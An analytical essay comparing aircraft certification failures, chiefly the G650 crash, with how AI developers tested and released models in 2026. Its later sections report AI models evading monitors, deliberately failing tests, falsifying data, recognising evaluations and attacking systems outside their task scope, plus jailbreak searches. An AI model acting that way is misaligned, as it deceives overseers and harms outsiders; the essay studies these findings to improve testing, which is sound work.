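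Gulfstream tried to solve the problem by changing how the pilots flew. In February 2011, a test team found that an abrupt pull of 70 to 75 pounds on the control column reduced the excess speed to about 3 knots. The legal limit was 75 pounds, and crews of average skill had to be able to repeat the technique. The engineer who led the tests doubted that the FAA's pilots would accept it.

On the day of the accident, the pilots pulled more gently. To keep the speed down, they held the target pitch of 9 degrees for less and less time before raising the nose further, and on the last take-off they didn't pause there at all. That take-off began about seven minutes after the previous one.

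Six days earlier, the lead engineer and a senior colleague had lowered the target pitch for this flap setting from 10 degrees to 9. Neither realised that the aircraft would then need higher take-off speeds.

### Two warnings before the accident

Near the ground, a wing produces more lift at a given angle of attack but stalls at a smaller one. Gulfstream allowed for this ground effect by subtracting 2 degrees from the angle at which the G650 stalled in free air. The figure came from wind tunnel tests and earlier programmes. In March 2011 the lead engineer reduced it to 1.6 degrees, apparently after misinterpreting flight data. Calculations after the accident put the actual reduction in stall angle at up to 3.25 degrees.

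| Accident take-off | Angle of attack |
|---|---|
| Expected stall in free air | 14.7° |
| Expected stall near the ground | 13.1° |
| Stick shaker setting | 12.3° |
| Stick shaker at its earlier setting | 11.6° |
| Actual stall | 11.2° |

Gulfstream had raised the stick shaker's setting in March because the shaker kept going off during take-off tests and invalidating them. Even at the earlier setting, the warning would have come after the stall.

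Flight tests had already contradicted the estimated stall angle. On 16 November 2010 a G650 rolled 8 degrees to the right just after lift-off. The test team decided that the pilot had raised the nose too far and repeated the test immediately.

The same thing happened on 14 March 2011. In the cockpit, the pilots first thought the aircraft had stalled, and the lead engineer worried that it had. But the angle of attack had reached only about 11.5 degrees, and he expected no stall near the ground below 13 degrees. He and a senior test pilot concluded that the aircraft had been disturbed sideways while its yaw damper, which helps to steady it, was off. Later analysis showed that the wing had stalled both times, at 11.6 degrees in November and 11 degrees in March.

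The engineers' reasoning in March was circular because they used their estimate of the stall angle to dismiss evidence that the estimate was wrong. An AI tester would make the same mistake by blaming a grading error for a model's surprising success merely because earlier tests had suggested the model wasn't capable of it.

Gulfstream had thoroughly analysed similar rolls on two earlier aircraft. Those rolls had occurred during certification flights, and the company's chief test pilot thought the FAA's participation might explain the extra attention. They were also harder to ignore, because one aircraft had struck its wingtip on the runway and the other had landed hard.

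### What the schedule contributed

Gulfstream's deadline for certifying the G650 came partly from FAA rules, which give an applicant for an airliner or business jet certificate five years to finish under the requirements in force when it applies. Gulfstream's five years ended on 28 September 2011, after which it would have to meet newer requirements. The company had also publicly promised to certify the G650 by the third quarter of that year.

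In July 2010, the FAA asked Gulfstream to adjust the schedule so that testing wouldn't suffer. On 31 March 2011, two days before the accident, the FAA refused a request to split one flight test authorisation into two parts and called the schedule "overly aggressive". The next day, Gulfstream told the FAA that it expected to submit its take-off and landing tests for authorisation on 23 April. The head of Gulfstream's flight test engineering group later said he didn't believe this date was achievable.

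A Gulfstream director told investigators that managers had avoided extending the schedule because people would then "take it a little bit easier". Managers of any large project might reasonably worry about that, but a schedule kept tight for this reason leaves little time to investigate unexpected test results.

The schedule comes first in the title of the NTSB's press release, *Aggressive Test Flight Schedule, Overlooked Errors Led to Stall and Crash*. The formal finding lists it only as a contributing factor, together with poor management of the test programme. The finding attributes the accident to the faulty speeds, the increasingly aggressive attempts to reach them and the inadequate investigation of the two rolls. Gulfstream denied that schedule pressure had contributed, but conceded that its ambitious timetable might have led to "a reluctance to challenge assumptions".

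The company had enough time to find the error. It had finished measuring the lowest possible lift-off speeds in November 2010, and those data could have shown that the target speeds were too low. But one engineer planned the tests, helped run them from on board, analysed the results and wrote the report. He finished a draft about a week before the accident, and the group that calculated the take-off speeds didn't review it until a month after the accident.

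The NTSB criticised Gulfstream for lacking adequate control gates, points where a manager must confirm that one task is complete before the next begins. With a gate between the November measurements and the March tests, someone would have had to either find the engineer some help or delay the flights.

### What changed after the accident

Gulfstream suspended take-off and landing performance tests until December 2011. The G650 received its certificate on 7 September 2012, less than a year after the original deadline. It still met the 6,000-foot guarantee at the higher speeds, partly because Gulfstream increased the aircraft's maximum take-off thrust by 5%.

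Gulfstream now calculates take-off speeds with a simulation and compares the aircraft's behaviour with the simulation's predictions during each test. If the aircraft behaves abnormally and nobody can immediately identify and correct the cause, testing stops until someone has explained the behaviour. The company also changed the stall warning to account for height above the ground, and created the post of aviation safety officer, which reports directly to its president.

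Ground effect had confused people outside Gulfstream too. The NTSB found conflicting claims in the technical literature about whether a wing's maximum lift coefficient falls near the ground. In October 2012 it asked the FAA to warn manufacturers that the coefficient can fall. The *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017), from the FAA's Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, covered stall in ground effect. The FAA issued revised guidance in September 2025, almost 13 years after the NTSB's request, although manufacturers could have learned about the problem much sooner from the accident report.

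### The Boeing 777-9

The Boeing 777-9, a large twin-engine airliner, first flew in January 2020 and still had no type certificate in September 2026. Boeing's test fleet had flown more than 4,700 hours, according to Avaz's Bosnian news report *Uspješan test iznad SAD*. Over a little more than six years, the whole fleet averaged about two hours a day. The rest of the time went on other parts of certification, including redesign, analysis and waiting for approval.

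The FAA has issued the 777-9's Type Inspection Authorization in phases. The agency approved Phase 4B, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA advances Boeing 777X certification as widebody nears commercial service*. Boeing had completed the flights in that phase by late June 2026, according to Up in the Sky's *Boeing-CEO over 777X* (2026), a Dutch account of remarks by chief executive Kelly Ortberg. Phase 5 would come next, after which Boeing planned to do function and reliability testing largely at the same time as tests for ETOPS, the approval that lets twin-engine aircraft fly routes more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport.

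An engine problem has complicated this plan. According to the Russian news report *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году* (2026), a seal inside the GE9X engine isn't durable enough. GE Aerospace has to test and certify a solution, and the FAA won't authorise Boeing's ETOPS flights until GE completes its certification plan. Ortberg acknowledged in September that some flight testing could continue into 2027.

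Boeing still expected to deliver the first aircraft that year. In June, Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing* described the date of the ETOPS tests as unknown. Ortberg has said that Boeing won't deliver any 777-9s before it has ETOPS approval, so the company can't postpone those tests to meet its delivery date.

The 777-9 has had a control gate of the kind Gulfstream lacked. The six-year wait doesn't by itself show that Boeing tested the aircraft well, because much of that time could have been spent waiting for parts rather than on careful analysis.

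### How long AI testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for GPT-4. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other improvements had made its evaluations more efficient.

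The periods stated in 2026 vary with the kind of work.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| METR's usual time-horizon measurement | At least one to two weeks |
| METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 | Ten business days |
| US government access under the June executive order | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| METR's study of internal data at Anthropic | About 11 weeks |

AISI's token limits can restrict testing more than the schedule does, because a model can use up its tokens long before the testers run out of days.

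OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after it first publicly warned about the model's cyber capability. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began rolling the model out to selected organisations, with restrictions on its cyber abilities. OpenAI had been testing Astra before the warning, so the 27 days don't cover the whole evaluation.

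Comparing those 27 days with the 777-9's six years would be misleading. If OpenAI had run a thousand copies of Astra continuously from the warning to the rollout, they would have accumulated 648,000 hours, nearly 140 times the flying hours of Boeing's test fleet. An hour of a model's work isn't equivalent to an hour of flight, but AI testers clearly have less need to wait for their tests to run.

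### Where the time goes

People still have to work out what the results mean. As an invented example, suppose that a set of tests takes 24,000 hours of running time and produces 60 strange results, each of which takes a specialist 10 hours to explain. With $c$ copies of the model and $s$ specialists, the total time in hours is about

$$\frac{24{,}000}{c}+\frac{600}{s}$$

if the specialists start when the runs are finished. A thousand copies would complete the runs in a day. Five specialists would then need 120 working hours each, or three weeks. Using ten thousand copies would save less than a day. If the testers had ten business days in all, the five specialists could explain at most 40 of the 60 results.

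Even a short run can produce a lot of material. One person spending 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the attack on Hugging Face would need about 15 working weeks to read them all. AI models can do much of the reading, but someone then has to check whether they missed anything important.

Some results show that the testers need a new test, and developing one can take longer than the original evaluation. METR was already warning about the limits of its task suite in May 2026, but its measurements with much longer tasks didn't appear until November. No one could have designed, timed and checked such tasks within a ten-day evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

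Retesting takes time too. OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and Gulfstream lowered its target pitch without recalculating the speeds. Both companies needed to test how their changes worked together. If a developer retrains a model to fix a fault two days before the testers' access ends, the testers may be able to confirm that the fault is gone but will have little time to find out what else changed.

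### The case for short tests

A developer can reasonably reply that models change every few months, so by the end of a year-long test most users would have moved to a newer one. Testers can also start on early checkpoints and use the final days to check what has changed. Once a model is in use, its developer can monitor it and withdraw it quickly. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, whereas Eclipse had to modify aircraft one by one.

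Delaying a release can also leave people less safe. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, defenders benefit from early access, especially if a less careful competitor is about to release something similar. Delay also doesn't remove every risk, because the developer's own staff may already be using the model.

These arguments are strongest for harms that appear quickly and that the developer can reverse. Monitoring may not reveal slow harm to a user who likes flattery, and no developer can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Early testing helps only if someone can show that the results still apply to the final checkpoint, which was difficult with Claude Mythos Preview.

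Critics of short tests can also point to failures that testers found late. In Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge, all the successes came in the last two of the seven days. Other attackers might have succeeded if the challenge had run longer.

The evidence that schedules have caused AI developers to miss warnings is much weaker than the evidence about the G650. The Financial Times relied on what people told it, while the NTSB had flight data, cockpit recordings, company documents and interviews. OpenAI said it launched the GPT-4o update because test results were good and users liked it. A deadline may have made the company less willing to investigate its testers' unease, but its published accounts don't establish that.

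A long minimum test period would not guarantee that anyone investigated unexplained results. Gulfstream had months to analyse its data. A developer could make better use of a short period by assigning someone to each unexplained result and requiring, before release, either an explanation or a written reason for going ahead without one.

### Who can stop the clock

At Roswell, several people could have stopped the tests. The lead engineer had told the team to abandon a take-off if the pitch reached 11 degrees early on. But the test cards didn't mention this limit, and the people involved understood it differently. Two take-offs before the accident, the pitch reached 11 degrees about half a second after lift-off, and the pilots continued. An engineer in a trailer beside the runway remarked that the pitch was a little high, but nobody there was assigned to monitor it or stop the test.

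The FAA could refuse to begin certification testing, but Gulfstream decided when to make its own development flights, so the refusal on 31 March didn't stop the take-offs two days later. Such a refusal can add to the pressure if the schedule isn't relaxed, because the company then has less time to do the remaining work. The FAA has more control over the 777-9's ETOPS flights, which can't begin without its authorisation.

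An AI developer can pause a model's schedule at any point before release. OpenAI did this for part of its work on Astra in August. METR, AISI and CAISI can tell a developer they need more time, but they can't force a delay.

An access agreement could let outside testers delay a model's release once, by up to two weeks, if they found a serious result that nobody could explain. The NTSB cites a similar US Air Force procedure, under which an unexpected result that warrants a safety-related pause puts the affected tests on hold until there is a plan of action. The developer and testers would have to define "serious" beforehand, because language models produce minor surprises all the time. Testers would use this power more freely if the developer couldn't replace them for the next model.

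## What a passed test permits: three AI release decisions of September 2026

When a new design has passed its tests, the FAA issues a type certificate. Under 14 CFR 21.45, the holder can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft of that design and, if its factory meets the FAA's quality requirements, a production certificate. An aircraft built under a production certificate normally gets its airworthiness certificate without further demonstration, although the FAA may inspect it. Tests on a handful of aircraft can therefore support the certification of thousands of others.

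These rights have limits. Pilots must stay within the limits in the approved flight manual, such as maximum speeds and weights, and major design changes need further approval. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, and flying an aircraft that doesn't comply is illegal. One such directive grounded all American 787s in January 2013.

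AI developers also test one model and then run many copies of it, but they choose the thresholds, judge the results and set the limits themselves.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. It treated the model as having reached only the lower threshold, and it rated the risk from misalignment as low. METR evaluated the model for ten days and contributed evidence on its AI research ability, but Anthropic made the release decision.

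A developer needs better evidence to decide that a model has not reached a threshold than to treat the threshold as reached. It can apply the safeguards without proving that the model has the ability, and if the model lacks it, some users get needless refusals. If the developer wrongly decides that the threshold has not been reached, dangerous abilities go without the safeguards meant for them.

Anthropic has sometimes relied on comparing a new model with an earlier one. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had assessed as very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. Such comparisons save a lot of testing, but any mistake in the older assessment carries over to the new model. The 737 MAX had a similar problem, because its certification as an amended 737 drew attention away from sensors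 that hadn't changed.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises another Anthropic assessment. It argues that Anthropic raised one threshold while calling the change a clarification. Opus 4.8 did not reach the new threshold, but that doesn't show whether it reached the old one.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a model needs. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

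The August warning about Astra, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), followed a few days of new test results and expert assessments. The company then gathered more evidence.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but memory may have helped. When it couldn't exploit the assigned flaw in one task, it used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this version, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

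OpenAI also had experts watch Astra attack a browser and an operating system. The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but not offer ideas. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's security features, so in aviation terms it failed conformity. OpenAI had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system in less than 12 hours.

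These results show that Astra could defeat two hardened targets. The threshold requires "many", so OpenAI had to generalise from these two, and it chose the more cautious classification.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Both relied on an internal report that OpenAI has published only in summary, partly because the details could help attackers. The safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that leaves a lot to judgement.

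Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get Astra within days of the first organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the released version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that attackers can use a flaw, and that businesses can't use it until an administrator turns it on. OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even outside cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

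Vetted defenders can get a less restricted configuration called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, it raised Astra's completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits from 2.4% to 92%. The same model can have different limits for different users, much as a flight manual might set different limits for different operations, but OpenAI can change its limits without asking a regulator.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. OpenAI released it anyway because its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions.

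OpenAI revised the system card after the release. On 9 September it expanded its explanation of why a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. On 29 September it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An agent that runs all the time may encounter situations that shorter tests didn't cover. An aircraft manufacturer making a comparably large change would need the FAA's approval.

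### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that the company had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

This shows that a bad result can stop a release even when no regulator can veto it. But OpenAI didn't add the results to its Astra system card, though that month's updates to the card covered two other models and dots. Without the failure rate and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell how bad the result was.

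Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra made no attempts to exceed its authority in two tests. GPT-6.1 Astra may be worse, or it may have been given harder tests, since OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing both models' results on the same tests.

### Passing at the critical condition

A stall test at the worst loading supports a claim about every approved loading, as long as engineers have correctly identified the worst one. The nail test on the 787's battery didn't support that kind of claim because it didn't use the worst conditions.

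AISI's tests of Astra suggest that a critical condition for an AI agent might be instructions that don't mention whether it could use the internet. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra took malicious actions outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) under such instructions, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled the internet out. AISI later reported a much higher rate, 29.2%, which may describe different runs.

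Vague instructions were the harder condition here. If that were true of agents in general, a model that behaved well with vague instructions should also behave well with clear ones. The reverse wouldn't follow, and a developer who tested only with clear instructions could easily miss the problem. At a rate of 2 in 500, there would be a 67% chance that it never appeared in 100 runs.

### Finding nothing

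Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra for OpenAI before the release. They found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. But OpenAI found jailbreaks in its own searches that got help with developing exploits, and it then added countermeasures. Its searchers could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies. The outside companies may have tested later or under a stricter definition, but a search can evidently miss jailbreaks that exist.

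A report that testers found nothing is a claim about their search, so readers need to know what access the testers had, how long they looked and what they would have counted as a finding. OpenAI reports that one part of its automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, but that figure measures effort and doesn't show how much the search covered.

Even thousands of runs without a failure may support only a narrow claim. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the $3/n$ rule, the rate with that explanation is probably below 1 in 6,600. But Apollo concluded that the low rates it measured weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo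 had only three days with the model.

*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, another LessWrong post, objects to broad claims about alignment based on counts of flagged behaviour in everyday tasks. The objection is fair when a developer concludes from such counts that a model is aligned, but it goes too far when applied to the narrower claim that Astra misbehaved less than Sol on the same tasks. That comparison is useful evidence for anyone choosing between the two models for similar work.

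### Failing when pushed

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous even when testers try hard to make it do so. Researchers call this an inability argument. It is stronger than a report that nobody observed the behaviour, because a model that lacks an ability can't use it, whatever its goals and whoever asks.

OpenAI relied on such an argument when it decided that Astra hadn't reached the Critical level for biology, which concerns helping experts develop novel threats. The company used four prediction tasks as stand-ins for skills those experts would need. The scores below are the best OpenAI reported for Astra or a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse.

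| Task | Threshold | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which animal receptors let a coronavirus enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The argument works if the tasks are easier than the dangerous work and require the same skills. In that case, a model that can't do the easier task shouldn't be able to do the harder one. OpenAI makes this case for the protein task, which is more constrained than designing something new. But it calls its thresholds preliminary, and for three of the tasks it set them partly through a survey of 14 outside experts.

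A model can also score low for reasons other than inability. In a test that OpenAI has since retired, models were shown five proteins, exactly one of which bound to a target. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0%, while Sol scored 7.6%. If a correct answer meant naming the right protein and no other, picking one at random would have scored 20%. Astra's 0% therefore suggests that it answered in the wrong way, perhaps by naming several proteins, and is weak evidence of how much biology it knew.

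A model could also fail a test deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this without being told to. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra deliberately failed the biology tests, but low scores are weaker evidence of inability if nobody can check for deliberate failure.

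Other failures result from a poor set-up rather than a lack of ability. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. When OpenAI's experts gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents, it broke into a hardened browser and operating system. The two groups may have defined "hardened" differently, but the set-up could also explain much of the difference in results.

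In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic's assessment of that model. Opus 5 failed some experiments partly because it wasted time. In one 24-hour study costing $10,000, it sat idle for eight hours. Mowshowitz argues that a smart user would have stepped in or tried again, so the failure didn't show what such a user could get out of the model.

Inability arguments also go out of date. A type certificate covers a fixed design, and an old aircraft gets a better autopilot only if someone installs one. But a model can become more capable with the same weights, because its users get better tools, longer runs and more effective prompts. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound for this reason. The developer would have to test again with the new tools to keep relying on the test results.

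### When a failure is more informative than a pass

If a search finds a real fault with probability $s$ and raises a false alarm with probability $f$, a finding multiplies the odds that there is a fault by $s/f$. A clean result multiplies them by

$$\frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

The table shows what happens to someone who initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a fault.

| Real faults found | False alarms | Chance of a fault after a finding | Chance after a clean result |
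|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 71% | 19% |
| 50% | 1% | 93% | 11% |
| 99% | 30% | 45% | 0.4% |

Most searches for rare failures in AI models probably resemble the top two rows. They miss many faults, but testers can often confirm a finding by reproducing it, so a finding is much stronger evidence than a clean result.

The exception is in the bottom row, where a very thorough test with an unreliable grader gives informative passes and doubtful failures. OpenAI found that the public grader for one of its cyber benchmarks sometimes misidentified the cause of a software crash, so it had to add another check. A failure is also less informative if the tested version differs from the released one, or if the model misbehaved only because it correctly recognised a simulation. AISI was still investigating whether that explained Astra's attacks.

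How much a single failure proves also depends on the claim being tested. One reproducible attack disproves the claim that a model never attacks outsiders, but it is weak evidence against the claim that the model does so less than once in 1,000 runs. Similarly, an aircraft can fail occasionally and still meet a certification rule that sets a maximum failure rate, but any flutter violates a rule that forbids it.

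### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the reasoning from tests to a decision. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A safety case contains a claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting them. A good one also includes the assumptions, so that a critic can challenge each one.

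OpenAI's published evidence for releasing Astra could be arranged like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Astra refuses most harmful cyber requests | It refused 91.5% in a set of jailbreak tests | Attackers' prompts resemble the test prompts |
| Widely usable jailbreaks are hard to find | Four companies found none that met the criteria | Attackers aren't much better or more persistent |
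| Astra rarely attacks outsiders on its own | It never attacked the decoy systems in one test | It behaves similarly in other settings |
| Monitoring stops serious misbehaviour | Monitors that saw its actions caught every attack on the decoys when OpenAI ordered Astra to attack | They act before the damage is done |

AISI's results count against the assumption in the third row. OpenAI acknowledges a problem with the one in the fourth, because the monitoring runs alongside the agent's work, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. For some requests, it can't pause the conversation automatically.

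Like an aircraft's two pumps, the layers also have to fail independently. Astra let through 8.5% of the requests in the first row, and a classifier fooled by the same prompts would catch none of them. OpenAI trains its biological refusals separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely.

Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases don't suit AI because they rely on precise specifications and known ways of failing. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it, often have no agreed standard of correct behaviour, and may build on another company's model that changes without notice. Aviation is less orderly than this contrast suggests. Boeing changed MCAS during flight testing without consistently updating its safety assessment. But aviation authorities can require a manufacturer to keep the design fixed after approval.

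Lee and colleagues propose that developers update safety cases continuously, that government bodies or accredited outsiders check them, and that a registry keep the approved versions. This would help when models change or when safety cases leave out assumptions. Somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't settle that, because a model can be safer than the last one and still too dangerous to release.

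A safety case could also state which events would reopen the decision. For Astra, this might be a published universal jailbreak, or a new set-up that pushed one of its biology scores over the threshold. OpenAI would still decide whether such an event had happened and whether to withdraw the model, whereas the FAA can ground an aircraft over the manufacturer's objections.
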